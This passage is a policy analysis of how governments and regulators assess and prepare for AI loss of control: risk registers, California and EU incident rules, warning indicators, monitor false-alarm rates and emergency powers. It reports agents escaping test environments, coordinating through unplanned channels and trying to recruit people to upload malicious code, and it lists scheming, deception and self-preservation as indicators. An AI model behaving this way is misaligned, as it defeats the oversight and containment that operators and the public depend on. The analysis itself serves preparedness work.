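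This matches the official total of seven. Defence Online also lists a cyber attack on police systems, which may be the criminal justice entry under another name. None of these entries is about loss of control, so the 2026 register has no such scenario unless officials rewrote an older entry to include it.

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include AI loss of control. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that AI was a chronic risk in the 2025 register and that the science department's AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios. The government therefore thought the possibility serious enough to write scenarios about it, but Jarvis did not say how many there are, how officials scored them or whether anyone has tested a plan against them.

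Also in February, an MP asked how the science department defined loss of control and whether other departments used the same definition. The reply in March (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) described the government's research but gave no definition. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) gave a short one, referring to the risk that "autonomous AI systems evade human oversight".

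This wording is much broader than the definition in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the American research organisation the Institute for Security and Technology. That definition requires that the operator be unable to prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted outcome. An agent that evades a monitor for ten minutes before someone switches it off would meet the government's description but not the institute's. The choice of definition greatly affects any likelihood score, because loss of control has already happened several times under the broad wording but may never have happened under the narrow one.

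Responsibility for AI has also moved towards the centre of government. Narayan (2026) writes in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the AI minister had a seat at the cabinet table by October. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced a new AI Cabinet Committee, chaired by the Prime Minister. A committee can settle disputes between departments, but it cannot easily do a risk owner's daily work, such as updating a scenario or checking that a hospital's backup plan works.

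Engineered biology is better covered. The Chronic Risks Analysis has an entry on the expansion of engineering biology, and the national register has acute scenarios for pandemics and for attacks with biological weapons. Much of the pandemic plan would still apply to an engineered pathogen, because hospital beds, vaccines and laboratories are useful in either case. But an engineered pathogen could spread faster or resist existing drugs, and a scenario based on natural diseases may not test for that.

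The acute scenario closest to an AI incident is digital resilience failure, which would have many of the same effects, such as hospitals without patient records and banks without payment systems. But unlike a faulty update, an AI system that was still pursuing a goal could react to technicians' attempts to remove it by copying itself to another machine or changing its methods. A plan that assumes steady recovery could therefore fail.

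### Hazard or driver

Loss of control belongs in a register of events only if it is a hazard itself, and not only a cause of other hazards. The three tests for UNDRR's hazard list are one way to check this, although the experts who wrote them did not publish a judgement on whether AI passes. The table applies the tests to AI and to an engineered pathogen.

| Candidate | Could affect a community | Measurable in space and time | Measures available |
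|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a technology | Yes | No, because it has no start, end or location | Different ones for each use |
| Cyber attack using AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI agent that exceeds its limits but that operators can stop | Yes | Mostly, from computer logs | Yes |
| AI system that nobody can stop | Yes | Partly, if it hides its activity | Prevention beforehand; afterwards, mainly relief from the consequences |
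| Release of an engineered pathogen | Yes | Yes, once people find cases | Usually |

AI as a whole fails the second test, as electricity would. It fits better among underlying drivers such as climate change, which the list leaves out. When AI helps someone design a pathogen or write malicious software, the resulting outbreak or attack is the hazard.

Loss of control is different because the harm originates in the AI system's behaviour. An assessor can in principle record when an agent left its permitted environment, which machines it reached and when somebody stopped it. The milder cases therefore pass all three tests about as well as malware, which is on the list.

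The third test is difficult to apply to the worst cases of loss of control, because the most direct measure, stopping the system, does not work. A strict reader could therefore exclude these cases while admitting less dangerous ones that operators can handle, which would be a poor result for a list intended to reduce disasters. Nobody can stop an earthquake either, so it makes more sense to count measures against the consequences, such as running a water plant by hand, as measures against the hazard.

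An engineered pathogen fits more clearly into national risk frameworks because it is a biological agent whatever its origin. The third test is harder to apply to mirror bacteria because nobody could recall them after a release. Prevention would still be possible, and more important for that reason.

### The case under the Sendai Framework

UNDRR's *Existential risk and rapid technological change*, a 2023 thematic study focused on AI and biotechnology, concludes that existential risk and technological hazards both fall within the scope of the Sendai Framework, the international agreement on disaster risk reduction. It argues that the risks of new technologies were often small compared with their benefits, but no longer are, because technology is changing faster than governments can manage it. New technologies have unintended effects, cause accidents and are misused, and the study concludes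 that a worst case on a global scale is increasingly likely.

The legal part of this argument is strong because the framework defines its scope broadly and does not require a disaster to have happened before. It is harder to show that the worst case is becoming more likely, for the same reasons that any estimate of frontier risk is uncertain. But a country can agree that the subject is within scope without accepting that claim.

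The Simon Institute, a Geneva non-profit that had campaigned on the subject at UN meetings, wrote the study at UNDRR's request. The study proposes 30 strategies for governing AI and biotechnology. The official midterm review of the Sendai Framework, published in March 2023, cites it several times.

National governments paid less attention to technological risk. Max Stauffer, the institute's co-head, told a UN meeting in May 2023 that a text analysis of the countries' reports for the review had found almost no mention of it. He argued that countries should put the existing framework into practice and did not need a new one. At the same meeting, Duncan Cass-Beggs, a former OECD foresight official, suggested that one reason for the omission was that no government department is obviously responsible for AI, and the departments that know most about it usually have the job of promoting it.

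India's representative, Pramod Kumar Mishra, was more cautious. He accepted that AI carried risks but compared it with nuclear energy and the internet, which had also caused fear while bringing large benefits, and asked whether governments wanted to create a fear that AI could destroy the world. His warning about tone is fair, but risk registers routinely include useful technologies that countries intend to keep using. The UK, for example, assesses accidents at chemical plants.

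The Sendai Framework's coverage of AI has so far had little practical effect. The framework is not binding, its targets count losses that have already occurred, and the 2025 hazard list still has no profile for AI. A disaster ministry that wants to include AI can use the study to show that it has the mandate, but ministries face no consequences for leaving AI out.

### Duties on developers in California and Europe

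California and the European Union have gone further by putting duties directly on the companies that build frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must do so in one of these ways:

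- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyber attack, or conduct equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The UK register reserves "catastrophic" for much larger events than California does. California's minimum for a catastrophe, 51 deaths or a loss of $1 billion (roughly £750 million), scores 3 out of 5, or "moderate", on the UK scales for deaths and economic cost. UNDRR's study of escalating hazards set its threshold for a global catastrophe at about a tenth of humanity, or some 800 million people. Anyone who compares estimates of "catastrophic AI risk" needs to check which of these meanings each estimate uses.

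California requires large AI developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also regularly send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The same office coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the law counts loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only when this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another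 company's network and hurt nobody might fall outside both categories. Such near misses are among the few sources of evidence about how a serious loss of control could begin.

The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models that could spread widely, including harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths for a risk to count as systemic. Developers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice adds detail, and every company following it must assess four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation.

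| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | More than 10²⁶ operations | Systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ |
| Minimum harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | No fixed number |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in urgent cases | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
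| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Neither law requires a government to write a national scenario. The companies judge how likely the harm is and whether their safeguards are good enough, although regulators can challenge them. A hospital manager learns little from a developer's framework about what to do if patient records become unavailable. A national register, however, cannot make a developer test its model. Incident reports from developers could eventually supply some of the evidence that national assessors lack.

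The UK has no equivalent duty. A parliamentary critic complained that promised binding rules for the most powerful models had stalled, according to Westminster Brief's *AI Systems Risks*. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* reports that in September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience recommended a UK law that would require AI companies to report serious incidents and would give ministers emergency powers. The Centre also wanted a national AI security strategy modelled on the one for biological security.

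In October 2026 the Cabinet Office said that the government would explore covering loss of control through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and its wider rules, and would look at how organisations could report near misses. This could produce better evidence than California's law because reports would not depend on someone being hurt. But the bill mainly puts duties on essential services, data centres and IT providers. A hospital can report that an AI agent entered its network, but only the developer may know why, so reports from essential services alone may leave out the cause.

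### The United States and Australia

RAND's assessment for the US government presents AI to emergency planners as a hazard in its own right. But it assigns no probability to that hazard, so it offers little help to an official deciding how to divide a budget.

Australia has no national risk assessment. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025) describes how researchers applied the UK's method to AI in Australia, asking 64 experts in AI and governance about five threats. The experts put the chance of harm from loss of control of AI at 10 to 20 per cent over five years. They put the chance of harm from AI that gives people access to dangerous capabilities, such as making biological weapons, at 40 to 50 per cent, and estimated that such harm would involve 201 to 1,000 deaths or A$2 billion to A$20 billion of damage a year.

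These results show that experts can fill in the UK's form for AI, but their likelihoods are not directly comparable with the UK's likelihood for a pandemic. The AI likelihoods are for any harm above nine deaths or A$20 million, which is close to the bottom of the UK scale. The pandemic likelihood is for an extreme scenario in which up to half the population falls ill. The researchers' conclusion that loss of control is comparable to a pandemic in both likelihood and consequence therefore makes the AI risk look larger than the experts' answers justify.

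The survey is more persuasive about gaps in responsibility. Between 78 and 93 per cent of the experts considered current government measures inadequate, depending on the threat. The researchers point out that Australia has regulators for AI in medical devices and aviation, but nobody is responsible for general-purpose AI. People who work on AI risk may be more inclined to call the measures inadequate, but anyone can check whether a responsible body exists.

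### An illustrative loss-of-control entry

The UK's new entry for a cyber attack on data infrastructure shows the detail the register requires. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the scenario is a sophisticated attack on one or more shared data centres. It has a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent and could cause up to 200 deaths and up to 400 casualties, at a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds. Recovery would take days to weeks, although restoring some information could take years.

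The table below is an invented entry for loss of control in a similar format. It draws on real incidents from the summer of 2026, when AI agents in test or development environments went beyond what their operators intended. Narayan told Parliament that one agent had used a previously unknown flaw to escape from an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through channels their operators had not planned. Some agents tried to get people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code.

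| Field | Illustrative entry | Can evidence fill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Loss of control of an autonomous AI system | Yes |
| Definition | People can no longer reliably constrain or stop the system's harmful behaviour | Partly: official wording is broader |
| Risk owner | BLANK | No: no public decision on a lead department |
| Type and period | Non-malicious, five years | Partly: no person intends the harm, but AI changes as fast as malicious threats |
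| Scenario | Agents escape from a developer's test abroad, take over servers in several countries and enter company networks to obtain computing power. The developer stops its own copies, but others continue. UK hospitals, ports and banks disconnect their systems. | Partly: escape, intrusion and coordination have happened; continued operation after a shutdown is an assumption |
| Likelihood | BLANK | No |
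| Deaths and casualties | BLANK | No |
| Economic cost | BLANK | No |
| Effect on essential services | Loss of records, payments and scheduling | Partly: past outages show the effects but not the scale |
| Behaviour, security, environment and international relations | BLANK | No |
| Duration | BLANK | No: depends on whether the agents resist removal |
| Confidence | Low | Yes |
| Variations | Someone releases the system deliberately; agents damage physical equipment | Partly |
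| Response needs | Isolate networks, cancel stolen passwords, restore clean backups, run services by hand, contact the developer and other governments | Partly: officials are still working out how to respond to agents |
| Related risks | Cyber attack, digital resilience failure, power outage | Yes |

Assessors cannot simply use an existing estimate for the likelihood. The 2022 forecasting tournament implies a chance of an AI catastrophe over five years of about 0.14 per cent according to the superforecasters and 0.8 per cent according to the specialists, which would score 1 and 2 on the UK scale. The Australian experts' estimate of 10 to 20 per cent would score 4. Much of the gap arises because the tournament forecasts were for the death of more than a tenth of humanity, while the Australian estimates were for more than nine deaths. Assessors therefore have to decide how severe their scenario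 is before estimating its likelihood.

The choice of period also affects the score. A yearly rate that gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance over five years gives about 4 to 9 per cent over two, so the lower end would score 3 instead of 4. Loss of control is an accident from the operator's point of view, which suggests using the UK's five-year period. But AI capabilities change so fast that the two-year period for malicious threats would suit it better.

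Researchers may take some time to fill in the blanks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) still lists methods for assessing loss-of-control risk among international research priorities. But planners could already use the fields for essential services and response needs. Even without a likelihood score, a water company can find out whether its staff could run the pumps for a week with every network disconnected.

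### Whether the entry should be public

The House of Lords Library describes the pathways to loss of control as theoretical and its likelihood and impact as uncertain, and some people would object that such an entry is speculation. The summer's incidents weaken this objection but do not remove it. They show that agents can take several of the steps in the scenario, but all the incidents arose in test or development environments, some with safeguards deliberately reduced. Narayan said that existing security measures and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. However, the organisations that the agents reached had met their countries' cyber security standards.

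In a November 2026 letter to the Prime Minister, the UK government's AISI said it believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). It added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The head of MI5 has also warned publicly about autonomous systems that may evade human control, according to a peer quoted in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*.

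The Institute for Security and Technology argues that even a 5 per cent probability of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. This is reasonable if the worst case is severe enough, but the figure is a threshold, not an estimate, so it cannot go in the register's likelihood field. The uncertainty is a good reason to leave that field blank, but a weaker reason to omit the entry. The register already includes digital resilience failure, whose likelihood is also very uncertain, and a pandemic from a pathogen that nobody has yet identified.

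Secrecy is a better reason for leaving out some details. A full scenario could show attackers which controls are weakest, or reveal information that a developer gave the government in confidence. The government already deals with this problem for terrorism and attacks on infrastructure by publishing short or grouped register entries. The illustrative entry would give an attacker little help. But if everything stays in an unpublished register, hospitals, councils and businesses cannot prepare for scenarios they have never seen. MPs learned of the scenarios only because one of them asked.

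Critics also worry that focusing on loss of control will draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as fraud and biased decisions. AISI has only a little over a hundred technical experts, so their time is limited. But the UK is already spending on the problem without a public scenario. The government has committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one on responding to incidents with AI agents, compared with £1.83 billion for a network of biosecurity centres. An entry would help people judge whether the £115 million is going to the right capabilities. Most of the preparations it would require, such as clean backups and manual operation, would also help after an ordinary cyber attack, and the chronic entry would still cover fraud and bias.

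The UK has limited power over the source of AI risks, because most frontier developers are abroad and anyone can download some capable models. In October, Narayan acknowledged that no single country could deal with these challenges alone. The Prime Minister wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would require developers to be open and to undergo independent checks.

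However, lack of control over the cause has never kept a risk out of the register. The 2026 edition includes severe space weather and a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve the UK or its allies. Britain could not prevent either, but it can prepare for failed satellites, disrupted trade or radioactive fallout. Britain's limited power is a much stronger objection to relying on national law to control developers. California can require reports from the companies based there, but those reports are exempt from the state's public records law. British officials who want to know about a near miss in San Francisco would have to get the information from the company or reach an information-sharing agreement with American authorities.

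## How assessments become warning, preparedness and response

An entry in a risk register is useful only if somebody acts on it. Planners use the scenario it describes to estimate what an emergency would require, compare this with what they already have, and decide what to buy or practise. They also need to agree in advance which signals should lead them to sound a siren, start a vaccination campaign or disconnect a computer network, because there may be no time to debate this during an emergency.

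### From a scenario to a budget

The UK government turns the worst-case scenarios in its classified assessment into National Resilience Planning Assumptions, which set out what responders should be able to handle. An invented county with three scenarios shows how this can work.

| Scenario | People who need shelter | Hospital cases on the first day | Days without mains power |
|---|---|---|---|
| River flood | 20,000 | 50 | 3 |
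| Ammonia release | 2,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Regional blackout | 500 | 80 | 5 |
| **Planning assumption** | **20,000** | **100** | **5** |

Each planning assumption is the highest number in its column. A county that meets all three can cope with any one of the scenarios, but perhaps not with two together. If the flood broke the ammonia tank, hospitals could receive 150 people on the first day instead of 100.

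Planners then look for gaps. Suppose the county's hospitals could admit 70 extra patients at short notice, which leaves them 30 places short. An exercise might show that a fifth of the nurses the hospitals planned to call in live across the river and could not get to work. If capacity falls in proportion, the hospitals could admit only 56 extra patients and would be 44 places short.

The government compares 23 national capabilities with its planning assumptions but keeps the results internal, so outsiders cannot see which ones fell short. Since September 2024 it has also assessed local responders, first on evacuation and shelter, then on subjects such as fuel shortages, cyber attacks and excess deaths. According to the Cabinet Office, this has helped departments find gaps between local and national plans. For example, a national plan might rely on shelters that a council has not booked.

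Exercise PEGASUS, the largest pandemic exercise in UK history, involved government departments, the devolved governments and local responders over three main days. Officials used its early findings in the pandemic strategy of March 2026 and aim to deliver a full report in winter 2026. An exercise reduces risk only if somebody fixes the problems it reveals. By June 2020, the government had completed only 8 of the 22 improvements recommended after Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 rehearsal for pandemic influenza, according to evidence given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

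### One capability for several hazards

A capability that helps in several emergencies can be worth buying even if no single hazard justifies the cost. Its yearly benefit is the sum, over all hazards, of the yearly chance of each event multiplied by the loss that the capability would prevent. Suppose a hospital could install backup power for £300,000 a year:

- blackout: 0.02 × £8 million = £160,000;
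- flood: 0.04 × £3 million = £120,000;
- storm damage to local power lines: 0.1 × £1 million = £100,000.

The total is £380,000, so the hospital should buy it, but three departments that each budgeted for one hazard would all refuse. The calculation assumes the events are separate, so it would count some benefits twice if the same storm flooded the hospital and brought down the power lines.

The table shows which needs several hazards share and which are specific to one.

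| Hazard | Backup power | Extra hospital capacity | Public communication | Specific need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Rarely | For months | Regular advice for months | Vaccines, tests and drugs |
| Nerve agent attack | Rarely | Within minutes | Immediate warning | Antidotes and decontamination |
| Flood | Yes | For days | Hours or days ahead | Barriers, pumps and boats |
| Blackout | Yes | For days | Before phone networks fail | Power stations that can restart without the grid |
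| AI agents spreading through company networks | Rarely | If hospital systems fail | By radio if networks are down | Ability to restrict AI services and isolate computers |

Public communication is the most widely shared need across hazards. On 8 January 2026, during a month of severe storms, the Cabinet Office sent two emergency alerts to about 500,000 people in Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly. It could use the same system to tell people to close their windows against a toxic cloud. In a blackout, it would have to send the alert early, because mobile service lasted only a few hours during the 2025 blackout in Spain andPortugal.

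### What shared planning leaves out

Capabilities shared across hazards mostly limit the harm once a hazard has reached people, and stopping the hazard usually takes something more specific to it. During a recent outbreak of meningitis B in Kent, health officials quickly set up local sessions to give people vaccines and antibiotics. They could run similar sessions for many diseases, but the vaccine protects only against meningitis B.

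Chemical antidotes are even more specific. Atropine counteracts some effects of nerve agents but does nothing for ammonia poisoning, which has no antidote. Nerve agents can kill within minutes, so ambulance crews need to carry atropine.

In an AI incident, the most useful measure might be to close an attacker's account or withdraw a model from service. The developer can do either for a model that runs on its own computers, but not for one that people have already downloaded. A government that wants to restrict a service therefore needs the legal power to do so, a contact at the company who can be reached at any hour, and another plan for models that nobody can withdraw.

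Planners who rank capabilities by the number of hazards they help with will tend to neglect measures specific to one hazard. They can avoid this by comparing each measure's cost with the losses it would prevent. If a nerve agent attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and antidotes would save 150 lives valued at £2 million each, the antidotes are worth up to £300,000 a year despite having only one use. Some measures are only partly specific. A factory that makes mRNA vaccines can switch from one disease to another fairly quickly, but it needs a new vaccine design each time.

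### The American move away from all-hazards planning

The United States had long used all-hazards planning. Its 2015 National Preparedness Goal drew on an earlier national risk assessment and stated that the country needed capabilities for all hazards because many different ones posed a significant risk.

*Executive Order 14239*, which President Trump signed on 18 March 2025, changed this policy. It required officials to review preparedness policies to "move away from an all-hazards approach", and to give states, local governments and individuals a larger role. It also called for a National Risk Register to quantify "natural and malign risks" to infrastructure and its users. The government would use those figures to guide intelligence work, investment and the federal budget.

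The order required a National Resilience Strategy within 90 days, by mid-June 2025, but the government published it a year late, in June 2026. The register was due by 13 November 2025, but the government does not appear to have published it, and the strategy still describes putting the register into practice as future work.

The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) argues that the all-hazards approach "has reached the limit of its utility". It says that the cost of disasters keeps rising, that policies deal with isolated emergencies instead of widespread disruption, and that the federal government carries the risk even for routine incidents.

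The complaint about priorities is partly fair, because a minister can't decide how much to spend on each shared need from a list alone. But a country can rank its risks and still plan for their common consequences, as the UK does. Rising costs are weak evidence against shared capabilities, since costs would rise anyway if more people built homes in places that flood. Whether the US federal government or the states should pay is a separate question.

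The strategy favours "realistic assessments rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". If officials treat every danger without a historical record as speculative, they could drop frontier AI and engineered pathogens from the register. It is also unclear whether the strategy covers accidents such as the CrowdStrike outage, which was neither natural nor malicious.

The National Risk Index, from the US disaster agency FEMA, compares places by their expected yearly losses, social vulnerability and resilience, but it cannot fill the gap because it covers only 18 natural hazards. *Disaster Risk* (2026), a review by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that FEMA had not considered what users need to know to apply the scores to decisions. GAO also recommended testing how much changes in data or method alter the scores, but the Department of Homeland Security rejected this because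 it had no plans to update the data.

Some all-hazards planning continues. FEMA requires states, territories and some cities to report each year on the threats they face and how ready they are. In February 2026 it proposed extending this requirement unchanged, according to PolicyRisk's *FEMA Surveys States on Disaster Prep* (2026).

FEMA's role is less settled. Gardner (2026), in *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission*, reports that FEMA's head, Cameron Hamilton, defined emergency management in September as the "strategic coordination of emergency services". In October he told states to prepare to handle disasters on their own, according to *'Batshit Insane'* (2026), a strongly critical report from the left-wing news site Common Dreams. Brown (2026), in *FEMA’s future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain*, found that FEMA was rebuilding after a year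 of upheaval but that states did not know what support they could count on.

This uncertainty makes it harder for states to plan. For example, a state that needs 20,000 shelter places and has 12,000 does not know whether federal agencies will supply the other 8,000 or whether it must find them itself. States could plan more easily around a clear refusal than around an unpredictable decision after each disaster.

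### When a signal should trigger action

A warning threshold is a level of evidence at which people have agreed to act. Outbreaks and industrial releases have thresholds based on long experience, but AI incidents do not.

| | Outbreak | Industrial release | AI incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early signals | Unusual cases, positive tests, virus in sewage | Falling pressure, gas detector readings | Unexpected network traffic, alerts from monitoring software |
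| Example of a threshold | 10 suspected meningitis cases per 100,000 people in a week | 160 parts per million of ammonia for an hour | No agreed threshold |
| Typical action | Mass vaccination | Evacuation or shelter indoors | Pause the model, close accounts, isolate networks |
| Time to decide | Days or weeks | Minutes | Possibly seconds, possibly weeks |

The meningitis thresholds come from WHO guidance for the part of Africa where large epidemics are common. A district investigates and prepares when it reaches three suspected cases per 100,000 people in a week, and starts mass vaccination at ten. Officials can trust these thresholds because they have seen many earlier epidemics. For a new disease they rely more on judgement, as they do when deciding whether to notify WHO under the International Health Regulations.

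Ammonia thresholds are based on evidence of how the gas affects the body. Under US guidelines, people who breathe more than 160 parts per million for an hour could suffer serious or lasting harm, or find it hard to escape. The life-threatening level is 1,100 parts per million for an hour, or 2,700 for ten minutes. Both life-threatening levels closely fit the rule that harm depends on concentration squared times exposure time, since 1,100² × 60 and 2,700² × 10 are both about 73 million.

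Operators also have to limit false alarms, because people stop responding to a siren that is usually wrong. A common solution is to install three detectors and act only when at least two signal a leak. Suppose each detector gives a false alarm on one day in 100 and detects 95 per cent of real leaks. If their errors are independent, the combined system gives a false alarm on about one day in 3,400 and detects 99.3 per cent of leaks.

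False alarms are a larger problem for AI because developers monitor so many sessions. Suppose one session in a million is dangerous, and a monitor catches 99 per cent of those but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. In 100 million sessions, it would flag 99 dangerous ones and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 1,000 would be real. A developer could respond to each alert by investigating it or pausing a single account, but not by shutting down the whole service. A second monitor would help only if it made different mistakes, which is unlikely if both are copies of the same AI model.

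In a July 2025 RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They also found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs are best.

China has gone further in classifying incidents. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Official guidelines for generative AI describe ten types of incident and four levels of severity, and cover prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI adds "yellow lines", where a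 developer should take extra precautions, and "red lines", where it may have to stop development or release. These lines apply mainly to what a model can do, so they could prevent an incident, but a hospital could not use them to decide when to disconnect its network.

The UK's scale for cyber incidents is based on how serious an incident is, so it gives little warning before one starts. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, notes that the National Cyber Security Centre placed 204 of 429 incidents in its top three categories in its 2025 review. Officials could also use the scale for an attack by an AI agent.

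### Warning indicators for loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology tried to provide earlier warning in February 2026 by borrowing a method from intelligence agencies. Analysts first list indicators, meaning behaviour that could signal loss of control, and then look for indications, meaning documented cases of that behaviour. The institute proposed seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that conflict with what people want;
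- manipulation of people, or coordination with other AI systems to get around human control;
- deception, including leaving out important information;
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or correction;
- acquiring computers, data, permissions or human help without authorisation;
- pursuing the wrong goal competently in a new situation, after appearing to learn the right one in training;
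- drift, in which a model's good behaviour gradually weakens during use.

It also defined a scale of warning levels.

| Level | Evidence, in shortened form |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
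| 4 | Widespread incidents, at least three indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fail, corrections do not work, and there is large-scale harm |

The scale lets people discuss evidence without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. The institute reported that all seven indicators had already appeared across experiments, academic research and real use, which seems to rule out levels 0 and 1.

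Its levels are hard to apply consistently, however. The AI agents that broke out of test or development environments in the summer of 2026 suggest level 1 by their origin, but they reached real organisations, which suggests level 2 or higher. The definitions do not specify how many incidents count as "multiple" or "widespread", or whether a case must meet every condition for level 4. Two governments could therefore assign the same incident different levels. Agreeing in advance how to classify a dozen past incidents would reveal many of these disagreements while little was at stake.

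### Plans and powers for an AI emergency

Most research on AI safety aims to prevent loss of control. Gruetzemacher (2026), of the Transformative Futures Institute, argues that very little of it covers what to do after control is lost, and proposes a framework for containing the system and making infrastructure and institutions more resilient.

Somani and colleagues group their recommendations into detection, escalation and containment. For detection, they want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control, improve tests and track large computing resources. For escalation, they recommend that developers write clear procedures and practise them, and that governments consider compulsory incident reports and protect employees who raise concerns. For containment, they recommend that developers prepare fast, flexible measures and that governments help prevent the theft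 of models.

The order of these steps matters, because containment may fail if an AI system has gained control of many resources before anyone notices. Ordinary security tools such as firewalls would help but might not be enough, and reporting deadlines alone would be too slow. Zhang and colleagues note that New York's new law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, by which time an agent could have moved between many computers. California's incident reports have a similar limitation.

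In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found that UK ministers lacked the legal powers to intervene in an AI crisis and relied too much on companies' voluntary promises. According to Whittaker, it proposed giving ministers legal powers to demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to models. Leading AI companies would also take part in regular tests of the national response. TIME suggested that the proposed law could be a model for other countries with limited jurisdiction over AI companies.

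Ministers do have one general power, under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, to make temporary regulations in a serious emergency if existing law is not enough. These regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament has not approved them. No government has used this power, and it would be difficult to write rules for an unfamiliar technology during a crisis. An American company might also dispute whether it had to obey. The case for a specific law is therefore strong, even if ministers could improvise without one.

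A power to restrict AI could also do harm. If hospitals and banks relied on a model, withdrawing it suddenly could cause the kind of disruption ministers wanted to prevent. A government might also misuse the power to block a service it disliked. A good law would specify the evidence ministers need before issuing an order, limit how long the order lasts and let a court review it quickly. Companies that depend on a model could prepare by practising working without it for a day.

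The UK government's stated arrangements are more general. A Cabinet Office directorate formed in 2025 works alongside the lead departments and coordinates the response to the most serious emergencies. In February 2026 an MP asked what mechanisms coordinated preparations for loss of control of AI. In March the AI minister, Narayan, described research by the AI Security Institute and up to £27 million for projects on keeping AI systems under human control, but named no coordinating mechanism. The government has since created a cabinet committee on AI and funded work on responding to AI agents. However, the Cabinet Office's local assessments cover cyber attacks and telecoms failures but have no separate category for AI.

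According to the OECD, specialist agencies in the United States usually manage a risk before an incident, while the response is more centralised. This arrangement suits familiar hazards for which one agency is clearly responsible better than it suits AI. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) called the government's AI Action Plan an ambitious foundation but found gaps in its coverage and unanswered questions about who has the authority to act. RAND has run exercises in which participants play senior national security officials facing an AI crisis, an inexpensive way to find such gaps.

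Countries may also need to act together before they have negotiated a treaty. Chatham House, a British policy institute, suggests adapting existing procedures. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to market shocks caused by AI. Adapting procedures would be faster than creating a new body, but it would work only for incidents similar to those an existing body already handles.

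### The PHP vulnerabilities of October 2026

An estimated 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had reported after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

Researchers normally report such flaws privately so that developers can prepare a fix before attackers learn about them. In this case, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), word leaked early and many people feared that attackers using AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

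Unlike a flood warning, a warning about a software flaw can increase the danger by helping attackers find the flaw. Developers therefore have to tell website owners enough to make them act without giving attackers useful details. The leak removed much of the developers' control over the timing of the warning.

Each organisation had to decide for itself whether to restrict its site. If a day offline costs £1 million and a successful attack would cost £50 million, going offline is worthwhile when the chance of a successful attack that day is above 2 per cent. Nobody could estimate that chance well. An organisation that could keep a simplified version of its site running would lose less money by restricting it, so it could reasonably act on weaker evidence.

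The speed of repair then mattered most. If a million servers need an update and half of those still without it receive it each day, about 31,000 are still vulnerable after five days. The last ones often belong to organisations without technical staff, which are also the least likely to hear a warning.

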